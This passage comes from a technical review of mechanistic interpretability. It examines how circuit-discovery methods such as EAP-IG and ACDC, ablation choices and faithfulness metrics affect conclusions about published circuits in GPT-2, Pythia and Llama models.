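To check that the consensus affects the model's output, Parekh patched activations from a prompt with a different answer into the consensus nodes. On average over 20 prompts, this moved the output logits 19.4 towards the other answer. Patching the same number of random nodes moved them 6.8, and patching nodes with similar influence moved them 1.6. Patching every node that any configuration had kept gave the maximum shift, 34.2, and the consensus achieved 57% of it.

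This is good evidence that the consensus nodes matter, although it is odd that nodes matched for influence did worse than random ones. It may not support the consensus method, however. Parekh's summary of tests with three configurations gives the same gap of 17.8 between consensus and matched nodes, and the three-configuration set in the main experiments was nested. If the patching check used that set, it tested the strictest single circuit. The check also covers nodes, while the inclusion frequencies are for edges.

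An inclusion frequency depends on the chosen family of thresholds, as Parekh acknowledges. Adding strict configurations lowers the frequencies of weaker edges, and adding loose ones raises them. One set of three configurations gave a consensus of 625 edges, and another gave 887. The frequency also partly repeats the influence scores used for pruning. In a grid of 25 configurations, edges that survived in all of them had about 70 times the mean influence of edges that survived in only one. Because every configuration starts from the same graph, an error in the transcoder or the edge weights can persist in all of them.

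### Why EAP-IG ranks highly in one comparison and fails in another

*MIB* ranks EAP-IG with blended inputs as the best method on average for finding circuits. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that EAP-IG circuits the same size as ACDC's recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger Pythia models, while ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99%.

Part of the conflict comes from what the two studies measure. *MIB* evaluates circuits of many sizes and combines the results into two scores, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, the full model's faithfulness, and lower is better. A method can do well on either score if its circuits become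 faithful at moderate sizes, even if its smallest circuits fail.

CPR also rewards circuits that favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. EAP-IG scored higher than EAP on nine of the eleven task-model combinations in *MIB*'s private test set, and on one of them its CPR reached 3.03, about three times the full model's level. CMD counts this overshoot as an error, so it is better for judging whether a circuit explains the model.

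The copying study tested accuracy at only one circuit size, that of ACDC's circuits. The researchers chose ACDC's thresholds so that its circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the control prompts, and they gave EAP-IG the same number of edges. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reach half of the model's accuracy. In the larger models, that was 14% to 27% of the graph.

Accuracy is also stricter than the faithfulness metric in *MIB*, which measures how strongly a circuit favors the correct answer. In the copying task, the circuit must rank the right token above every other token in the vocabulary, so it can fail even if it still ranks the right token above a particular wrong one.

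The selection step probably explains much of the remaining gap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ranked edges by their EAP-IG scores and kept the top ones without checking that they connect. If the circuit includes an edge from A to B but no edge out of B, the first edge can't affect the output. Wu and colleagues use a greedy search and then remove such dead ends. On two agreement prompts for GPT-2 small, this removal left 712 and 754 edges in circuits with a target of 826.

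Leaving edges out of a circuit can also do more damage than you would predict from their scores. In Pythia-1.4b, the EAP-IG and ACDC circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.28 at equal size, so EAP-IG found about 44% of ACDC's edges. If copying needs several steps in sequence, losing one edge at each step can stop it. ACDC guards against this because it tests each edge with all earlier removals in place, whereas EAP-IG scores every edge in the intact model.

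The two results are therefore compatible. EAP-IG's scores are good enough to find faithful circuits if the circuits can be fairly large, but taking the top-scoring edges is a poor way to build a small one. The copying study did not combine EAP-IG's scores with a search that keeps the circuit connected, so it can't separate the quality of the scores from the effect of how the edges were selected.

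## Retesting published circuits

Researchers found the IOI, docstring and years circuits by hand, and each team tested its circuit with one set of methodological choices. Later studies kept these circuits fixed and changed only the testing method, so any change in the score comes from the method.

### The IOI circuit under other ablations

Wang and colleagues' score of 87% comes from mean ablation of nodes, with each token position treated separately. Miller and colleagues express the score as

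score = circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference × 100%

A score above 100% means the circuit favors "Mary" over "John" by a larger margin than the full model does, and a score below 0% means the circuit favors "John". The study then varied the test.

| Original choice | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate nodes | Ablate edges | Much higher |
| Replace with averages | Replace with activations from one prompt with three other names | Lower, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant |
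| Treat each token position separately | Treat a component as in or out of the circuit for the whole sentence | Lower |
| Pool both name orders | Score each order separately | Higher for "John and Mary … John" than for "Mary and John … John" |
| Average over few prompts | Average over more prompts | Higher |

With edge ablation at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this the most worrying result because the test best matches how Wang and colleagues described their circuit, by edges and positions.

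Edge ablation removes everything that node ablation removes, plus any connection between two circuit heads that the circuit doesn't list. Treating positions separately also removes more than ignoring them. In both comparisons, the score was higher when the test removed more of the model, so the omitted connections and positions seem, on balance, to work against the correct answer. A score above 100% is a sign that the circuit lacks them. In the larger Pythia models of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, however, scoring by edges gave much lower accuracy than scoring by the components where those edges start.

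The size of the averaging set matters because an average over a few prompts retains some information about the names in them. Miller and colleagues suspect that this information pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while an average over many prompts only removes information. Averaging over about four prompts was enough to reproduce the 87%. Their comparison of nodes and edges averaged over 100 prompts, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original score.

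They conclude that another method could have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit, and so to a different algorithm. Their evidence comes from the compiled X-Proportion model, where the correct circuit depends on the ablation used. The experiments on GPT-2 small can't support the conclusion because they rescore one fixed circuit.

### When the ablation supplies the answer

A circuit can also outperform the full model because the testing procedure performs part of the circuit's computation. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit on sentences that repeat both names. In one variant, they added "Mary was happy" to the standard sentence, just before John gives the drink. A circuit that discards the repeated name should fail on this variant because both names are repeated. In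 another variant, "Mary" occurs three times, so a circuit that discards the most frequent name should answer "John". They tested 200 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The extra mentions of "Mary" made the task harder for the full model but barely affected the circuit. Nainani and colleagues traced this difference to the ablation. The circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", because no other name repeats in the original prompts. The test therefore replaces these heads' output at the second "Mary" with an average, so only the repetition of "John" reaches the S-inhibition heads. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention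 between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the circuit, it attends mainly to "John", which is always the right name to suppress.

The effect does not occur on the original prompts, so it doesn't explain the scores above 100% that Miller and colleagues found there. But it does show a risk of testing by position, because the list of positions already contains the information that "John" is the name to avoid, and the circuit gets credit for it. Wang and colleagues had designed similar sentences to mislead the model, but they ran only the full model on them, so they could not have seen this effect.

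### Dividing before or after averaging

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided. A researcher can instead calculate a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |

Suppose a circuit scores 3 and 1 on two prompts where the full model scores 4 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's mean score by the model's gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5), or 89%, which suggests that the circuit falls slightly short of the model. Averaging the ratios for each prompt gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%, which suggests that the circuit overshoots the model by more than a third. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit when they divided before averaging.

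Researchers still use both methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* divides one mean by another. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, averages the score of each prompt so that a few prompts with large effects can't dominate the result. That concern is fair, but the mean of ratios has a worse problem, because if the full model barely favors one answer over another on a single prompt, that prompt's score can be arbitrarily large and outweigh all the others.

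### Extreme scores on single prompts

When Miller and colleagues measured the IOI circuit's faithfulness on individual prompts, some outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. They worry that a circuit can match the model on average because very high and very low scores cancel out. If so, choosing circuits by their average score would partly favor those whose scores cancel this way. They recommend testing the worst case as well as the average.

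Wu and colleagues, in their study of variance in circuit discovery, reply that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. If the circuit has a logit difference of 2 and the full model has one of 0.01, the score is 20,000%, although the two differ by less than 2 logits. Similarly, in the two-prompt example, the circuit is off by 1 on the first prompt and by only 0.5 on the second, yet the second has the more extreme score.

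Wu and colleagues first ruled out the possibility that the circuit fit some prompts badly because it was based on averaged edge scores. They did this by finding a separate circuit for each prompt. For one subject–verb agreement template in GPT-2 small, most of these circuits matched the model well, but on one prompt the error was about 20 times the model's own effect, measured as the change in the metric from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Across prompts, the relative error tended to be largest where the model's effect was close to zero, while the absolute error tended to grow with the effect.

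Division alone doesn't fully explain this. If a weak prompt scaled down every edge's contribution by the same factor, the circuit would miss the same share of the effect as before. Wu and colleagues found that the contributions of the strongest edges shrink much more than those of the weak ones, which they call selective contribution scaling. Suppose the edges in the circuit contribute 10 on one prompt and those outside it contribute 1, so the circuit misses 9% of the effect. On a weaker prompt the contributions might be 0.5 and 0.8, and a circuit of the same size would miss 62%.

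The trends generally held for three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The years task was a partial exception, because the absolute error first rose with the model's effect and then fell. Wu and colleagues left out the upper part of the range when they calculated that correlation.

A circuit's score on one prompt can also change erratically with its size. On the prompt with the worst score, the relative error was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 for larger ones. A small circuit can match the model's output on one prompt by chance and stop matching it when edges are added, even if the larger circuit is closer to the model overall. Wu and colleagues therefore also report the worst error among circuits of a given size or larger.

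Wu and colleagues tested automatically discovered circuits, not the manual IOI circuit, but their explanation of the outliers is still convincing because the arithmetic is the same for any ratio. However, a few near-zero denominators have little effect on the median or the middle half of the scores, so they are unlikely to explain the spread of up to 50 points that Miller and colleagues found, or the median well over 100% under edge ablation. The ratio of means, which Wu and colleagues recommend, can also hide errors that cancel out. If the model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit has 7 and 1, the score is 100%. Reporting the absolute error for each prompt would reveal these errors without creating artificial outliers.

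### The docstring and sports circuits

Heimersheim and Janiak tested their docstring circuit by replacing node activations with activations from prompts that had other parameter names, then counting how often the right name ranked first. Like Wang and colleagues, they described the circuit by edges and positions but did not test it by ablating edges. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit did much better with average activations than with activations from another prompt. They think Heimersheim and Janiak would have trusted their circuit more if they had ablated edges with averages, and less if they had used activations from another prompt.

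Restricting the docstring circuit to its specified positions gave low scores with both node and edge ablation. This suggests that its heads are also necessary at positions the description leaves out. The same restriction raised the IOI circuit's score, so neither version is always stricter.

Circuit scores in newer models also depend on the replacement activations. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that fewer edges carry a behaviour, then tests the resulting circuits with activations from corrupted prompts. When it used average activations instead, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. Circuits in models without the extra training were similarly sensitive when the test removed a comparable share of edges, and those that withstood other replacements generally kept most of the graph. Averages were the harder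 test for two of the further-trained models, but had been the easier one for the original docstring circuit.

The sports circuit gave the sharpest contrast. It comes from work by Nanda and colleagues on how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. A prompt gives one example, Tiger Woods and golf, and then asks for the sport of Phil Simms, who played football. The answer counts as correct if football scores higher than both basketball and baseball, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. Ablating the whole model by replacing its activations with their averages gives roughly the same accuracy.

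With activations from a corrupted prompt patched in, the circuit and the fully ablated model both had 0% accuracy. Missing information alone can't push accuracy below chance. The corrupted prompt names a player of a different sport, such as Babe Ruth, so the patched activations carry the answer "baseball". The circuit therefore has to outweigh a competing answer, which it doesn't have to do under mean ablation. Nanda and colleagues had not claimed to have the full circuit, however. They wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, and Miller and colleagues accept that the 0% does not refute the original hypothesis.

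### Searching for the worst prompts

KL divergence is not divided by the model's effect, so a test based on it avoids the artificial outliers. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used it in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* to look for prompts on which the IOI, docstring and years circuits fail. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, ablated every edge outside the circuit with corrupted activations, and recorded the divergence from the full model for all million pairs.

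This main test used freely mixed prompts, so the corrupted IOI sentence could mention a different place and object. Another version used matched pairs that differed only in the names, as in earlier work.

| Circuit | Pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
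| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Years | Mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Years | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The choice of pairs changes the average more than the choice of circuit does. In defence of mixing, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the proposed IOI mechanism depends only on names, so a different place or object should make no difference. Mixing is a reasonable test of that explanation, but a less fair test of the circuit as a set of edges, because the original researchers selected those edges with the rest of the sentence held fixed. A circuit can omit everything that processes the object and still correctly describe how the model processes the names.

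In the worst mixed pair, for example, the clean sentence is "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and the corrupted one has Daniel giving a drink. The full model answers "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three answers are "them", "the" and "Daniel". In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted prompt, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit predicts "file" in all seven, although the clean prompt doesn't contain it. As in the sports task, some of the measured failure comes from an answer that the replacement introduces.

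The matched pairs give better evidence against the IOI circuit. In each of the ten worst cases, the full model correctly predicts the recipient's name, while the circuit predicts the giver's. In one, Alicia and Steven have fun at the hospital and Steven gives a kiss. The model predicts "Alicia" and the circuit predicts "Steven". The circuit is supposed to explain how the model suppresses the giver's name, and these are ordinary sentences from the task.

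uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst IOI sentences involve romantic objects, and suggest that these may activate parts of the model that are otherwise dormant. "Kiss" or "necklace" appears in six of the ten worst mixed pairs and seven of the ten worst matched ones, although the dataset has eight objects. When they grouped all the pairs by object, these two again did especially badly. But four of the six mixed cases are the same clean sentence, and "basketball" accounts for the other four pairs, including the very worst. They have not found a mechanism, so the pattern is a lead for further work.

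The years circuit performed best. Among mixed pairs, it did worst on those that combine a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, with a corrupted year ending in 01, which allows almost any. Even on these, its top answer was the same as the model's. With matched pairs, the top answers sometimes differed, but the circuit's were all valid years in the ten worst cases.

A search like this can bound how often large errors occur, but it can't prove that no worse prompt exists. If a researcher draws 1,049 independent pairs, the error at the 99.5th percentile of the sample is an upper bound on the 99th percentile for all pairs, with 95% confidence. The remaining 1% of pairs can still have errors of any size.

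### Statistical tests of circuit claims

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without knowing what a poor circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of these are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outperform the full model on about half of the prompts, within ten percentage points.
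- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

The tests covered two compiled models, which passed, and four circuits from trained models. The induction circuit is the one Conmy and colleagues found in a two-layer model. The percentages show how often each circuit outperformed its model.

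| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Fails (3%) | Passes | Passes |
| IOI | Fails (24%) | Fails | Fails |
| Years | Fails (7%) | Fails | Fails |
| Docstring | Fails (10%) | Fails | Unclear |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper contradicts itself about whether that circuit is minimal. The main text says it is, but the appendix says that only the induction and compiled circuits are minimal, and that fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from random ones.

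The equivalence test does not measure the size of the differences. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 too low on every prompt would fail completely, but one that is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. The failures show that the circuits usually do the task less well than the models, but not by how much. The induction circuit's pass on the independence test is also weak evidence, since the dataset has only 40 text sequences and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real dependence. They also tested this circuit by replacing activations with zeros, as Conmy and colleagues had done to find it. The IOI circuit did not have this advantage, because Shi and colleagues tested it with activations from corrupted prompts instead of the original averages.

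Minimality is the most informative of the three. Shi and colleagues removed edges from least to most important and could drop about 20% of the IOI circuit and about 50% of the years circuit with little loss of faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness did not change steadily as they removed edges, which they link to the negative heads.

They also compared each circuit with 100 random ones, built from random paths between input and output. The IOI and years circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is good evidence that the manual circuits contain important edges, though a large random circuit can do badly just because it lacks a few of them. Ablating any of the four circuits also did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model.

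When activations were replaced with corrupted values, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on the IOI and years tasks, which casts doubt on damage as a measure. This did not happen when activations were replaced with zeros. Replacing every activation with its corrupted value gives the model's output on the corrupted prompt. If that prompt uses unrelated names, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" should be near zero. Ablating only the circuit leaves other components active, and if these lower the score of "Mary", the logit difference can fall below zero and end up further from its original value.

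### The years circuit in later work

The circuit of Hanna and colleagues (2023) for the years task was the most faithful of the three in the search for bad prompts, but it failed the minimality test by the widest margin. Both results can hold because extra edges do little harm to faithfulness. Also, Shi and colleagues ran the minimality test on a simplified version of the circuit by Conmy and colleagues, not on the original.

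Other studies support the circuit's central parts. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) kept the circuit's attention heads and scored it at 0.768 with all MLPs intact and 0.727 with most of them ablated, a small difference. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) split the MLP layers into learned features and traced one prompt. As in the original study, the MLP in layer 10 was important and received its information through head 9.1.

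*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) checked four of the original claims about which components depend on which. For each claim, it used 100 prompts to rank everything that feeds the receiving component by estimated contribution. The highest-ranked member of each named group was in the top four, but only when the study excluded components in layer 0. When it included them, the same members ranked near tenth.

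The test counts only the highest-ranked member of a group, so large groups can pass easily. For example, one claim names six heads that feed the MLP in layer 8. In a pool of 30 components, the best of six heads chosen at random would rank between fourth and fifth on average. The claim that the MLP in layer 9 relies on the MLP in layer 8 has much stronger support, because it names a single component, which was the largest contributor with or without layer 0.

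*What Survives Distillation?* (2026) seems to point the other way, but it shows that a smaller model can do the years task and gives little evidence about whether GPT-2 small uses the circuit that Hanna and colleagues described. The paper reports that DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2, keeps 87.7% of GPT-2's performance on the task, although only two of the six circuit heads exist in it. Those two heads, 0.1 and 1.5, are not among the eight that the contextual decomposition study lists for the original circuit. A head's number also doesn't identify the same head in another model, so DistilGPT-2 may compare the years using heads that have different numbers.

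## Whether two different circuits are two different mechanisms

Suppose a researcher finds one circuit with prompts made of common words and another with prompts made of rare words, and the two share only half their edges. The model may process rare words differently. But the search may also return a different circuit for every new set of prompts, or the model may contain several sets of edges that perform the task equally well, and the search may have found two of them.

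The overlap between the circuits can't separate these explanations, but two further tests help.

| Explanation | New search on prompts of the same kind | Each circuit tested on the other kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Circuits differ about as much as before | Both circuits work |
| Several equally good subgraphs | Circuits may differ too | Both circuits work |
| Different computations | Circuits differ less than before | The circuits fail |

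When a search returns different circuits, it is hard to tell whether the cause is noise or the existence of several equally good subgraphs, because noise can affect which of those subgraphs the search returns. Méloux and colleagues point out that a larger dataset could reduce the noise, but a model with several valid circuits would still have them even with unlimited data.

### How much circuits change when the prompts change

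Méloux and colleagues measured sampling noise by bootstrap resampling. They drew 100 datasets from the prompts they already had, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search on each. They also tried freshly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of EAP-IG circuits.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
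| Years | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
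| Mean | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

If two circuits of equal size have an overlap of 0.561, each shares about 72% of its edges with the other. The three means are not quite comparable because the paraphrase mean leaves out subject–verb agreement. On the five combinations that all three tests cover, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the kind of prompt than the individual edges are to sampling noise. The gap between bootstrap and fresh datasets is hard to interpret this way. A bootstrap dataset is meant to imitate a fresh one of the same size, so the two should give similar overlaps. The circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on the IOI task, they disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under bootstrap resampling and on 15% with fresh datasets. The two tests probably differed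 in something besides the sampling method, such as dataset size.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Only one of their eight combinations, agreement in GPT-2 small, meets this minimum. That result is odd because the reported KL divergence is exactly zero, although the circuit and the model disagree on 8% of prompts.

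The threshold is also strict for circuits as small as some of the Llama ones. If a new search replaces one edge of a seven-edge circuit, the two versions share six of eight distinct edges, a Jaccard index of 0.75. The index counts weak and strong edges equally, so a circuit can fail because its weak edges change even if its strong ones stay the same.

In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between circuits sometimes fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around one value. A search that switches between a few equally good circuits would produce this pattern, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a few borderline edges could also produce it.

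### Counting every circuit in a small network

In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network that computes XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran each candidate circuit alone, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

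They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. On average, 535.8 different readings were consistent with a circuit's activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under patching. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 perfect ways to place them in the network.

Sampling noise can't explain this result, because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons wide to five. The median fell when the network had to learn several logic gates at once, but adding gates beyond four didn't noticeably lower it further. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

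These counts exaggerate the number of mechanisms. A circuit with one harmless extra edge counts as a new circuit, and the test accepts any subgraph that gives the right answers, whether or not the intact network relies on it. A stricter test would also require an explanation of why the excluded parts don't matter. Méloux and colleagues argue that choosing the smallest valid circuit would not settle the question, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

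### Circuits for rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looks for the same problem in language models. Each prompt in its copying task contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the model's training data. A fifth condition, the control, draws words from all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency.

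The rule is the same in every band, and the researchers used only lower-case words of matched length across bands. For the corrupted prompts, they replaced the repeated five words with random ones from the same band. They ran ACDC on three separately drawn datasets for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy gain, same band | Accuracy gain, other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
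|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rare and common words overlap by 0.366, while two circuits from the same frequency band overlap by only 0.385. Most of the difference therefore appears even when the kind of prompt stays the same, so the low overlap between rare-word and common-word circuits is weak evidence of two mechanisms. The frequency band does affect which edges ACDC selects, but it changes the overlap by only 0.013 to 0.032.

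To test whether the differences matter, the researchers started from the edges found in all five conditions, the universal core. They added the edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the other conditions:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the same band

The added edges helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by less than 0.03.

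The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, but its figures suggest that the researchers added more than these. In all five models, the gain on the same band equals the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit, so they seem to have added every edge of the band's circuit outside the core, including edges shared with some other bands. Part of the transfer is then unsurprising, and the experiment is weaker evidence about truly band-specific edges. It still shows that whole circuits carry over. In Pythia-1.4b, they averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the other conditions.

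In Pythia-1.4b, cutting a circuit down to the universal core kept only 14% of the circuit's accuracy. A larger core, made of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy in all four models above 70 million parameters.

Interchangeable edges would explain why the majority core works but the edges shared by all five circuits don't. Suppose every circuit needs edge A and either B or C. If three circuits contain B and the other two contain C, only A is in all five, and A alone doesn't work. The majority core contains A and B, which is enough.

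### How well the result holds up

Moving to the next higher or lower pruning threshold changed transfer efficiency by at most 5.5 percentage points. Circuits found with EAP-IG, which selected largely different edges, also had no consistent advantage on their own band, and the largest advantage at any circuit size was 4.6 points.

The researchers also ran a test that doesn't depend on the circuits. They copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m. By then the stream probably contains the answer itself, so the test shows that the model represents answers the same way for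 all bands, but it is weaker evidence that the model computes them the same way.

Circuits kept a small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 on their own band. The researchers attribute it to resample ablation because it disappeared with zero ablation and was not statistically significant with mean ablation. Neither result is strong evidence for that explanation. With zero ablation, the added edges gave the three largest models almost no gain on any band, which left nothing to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, about 0.05 to 0.07, but too variable to be significant. Circuits may therefore still specialise slightly by frequency.

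Average transfer also hides a difference between the two directions. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands had 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands had 71.7% accuracy on the rarer ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this to the circuits' sizes, since those for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. That fits a second experiment on subject–verb agreement, in which circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger and the difference was reversed in four of the five models.

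The agreement experiment, which used another 75 circuits, otherwise gave a similar result. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% for the three bands with matched word lengths. Only Pythia-410m showed a significant advantage on the same band, of 1.9 percentage points.

### Edge-level and source-level scoring

All these accuracies come from edge-level scoring, which keeps clean activations only on the edges in the circuit. Source-level scoring is more lenient because it keeps clean activations on all outgoing edges of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit.

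In a hypothetical model, A sends information to B and directly to the output, and B and D also send information to the output. The full logit difference is 3.5, of which A contributes 2 directly, B contributes 1 and D contributes 0.5. Corrupted edges contribute nothing. The proposed circuit has two edges, A → B and B → output.

| Edge | In the circuit? | Edge-level scoring | Source-level scoring |
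|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | Yes | Clean | Clean |
| B → output | Yes | Clean | Clean |
| A → output | No | Corrupted | Clean |
| D → output | No | Corrupted | Corrupted |
| Resulting logit difference | | 1 | 3 |

The circuit reproduces 29% of the logit difference at edge level but 86% at source level, because source-level scoring restores A's direct connection to the output. Two circuits with the same source components but different edges get the same source-level score, so source-level scoring is unsuitable for testing whether a difference in edges matters.

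*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applied both methods to the universal core. Source-level accuracy was higher than accuracy under the stricter method by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4b, where the two scores were about 97% and 12%. The core is an incomplete circuit, so these gaps show how much source-level scoring can overstate accuracy, and published circuits are not necessarily overrated by the same amount.

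The paper recommends treating source-level results as an upper bound. They aren't always one, because restored edges can also work against the answer, as they seem to in the IOI circuit.

### A control with two real mechanisms

High transfer means little unless the tests can detect a difference, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. With one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what followed it. With the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised in training.

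Seven models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers ablated the attention heads in the last three of the four layers, and then the MLPs in the same layers. In six of the seven models, ablating attention damaged copying but not memory, and ablating the MLPs did the opposite. The researchers used these six models for the control.

| Comparison | Overlap | Result of the transfer test |
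|---|---|---|
| Same rule, new prompts | 0.789 | Accuracy almost unchanged (ratio 0.999) |
| Different rules | 0.211 | Accuracy 57.7%, transfer efficiency −0.056 |

The scoring compares only the two rules' answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Edges specific to one rule were useless for the other, so the same procedure can detect separate mechanisms when they are as different as copying and memory. We don't yet know whether it would detect two partly overlapping mechanisms in a model trained on ordinary text.

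The frequency study is also limited to one family of models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. The smallest accuracy advantage it could reliably detect was between 0.013 and 0.026, depending on the model. ACDC kept or removed each edge for all token positions at once, so the study would miss cases where two bands use the same edge at different positions. It would also miss differences between features inside a component. The study doesn't establish whether the model has several independent routes to the answer or one redundant mechanism from which ACDC keeps different parts. Researchers would have to ablate several of the circuits together to distinguish these possibilities.

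### Sentence templates

Changing the form of a sentence can affect the circuit much more than changing the frequency of its words. Wu and colleagues used the conductance method to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, making the circuits large enough to bring the average relative error below 20%. The circuits fell into two groups, depending on the prompt's template. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially, but circuits in different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also varied by template on the IOI task and in Pythia-160M.

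Part of the division may come from the corrupted prompts. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that changes between the clean and corrupted prompts is the last word, directly before the verb. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", it comes much earlier, so attention heads have to carry its number forward. Patching therefore traces a different process in each template. The two processes are arguably different computations, but they may also be parts of one mechanism that a single template doesn't fully exercise.

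Wu and colleagues report a transfer test for these two prompts. The circuits each had more than 700 edges and shared about 164, an overlap of 0.126. The scores are probability differences.

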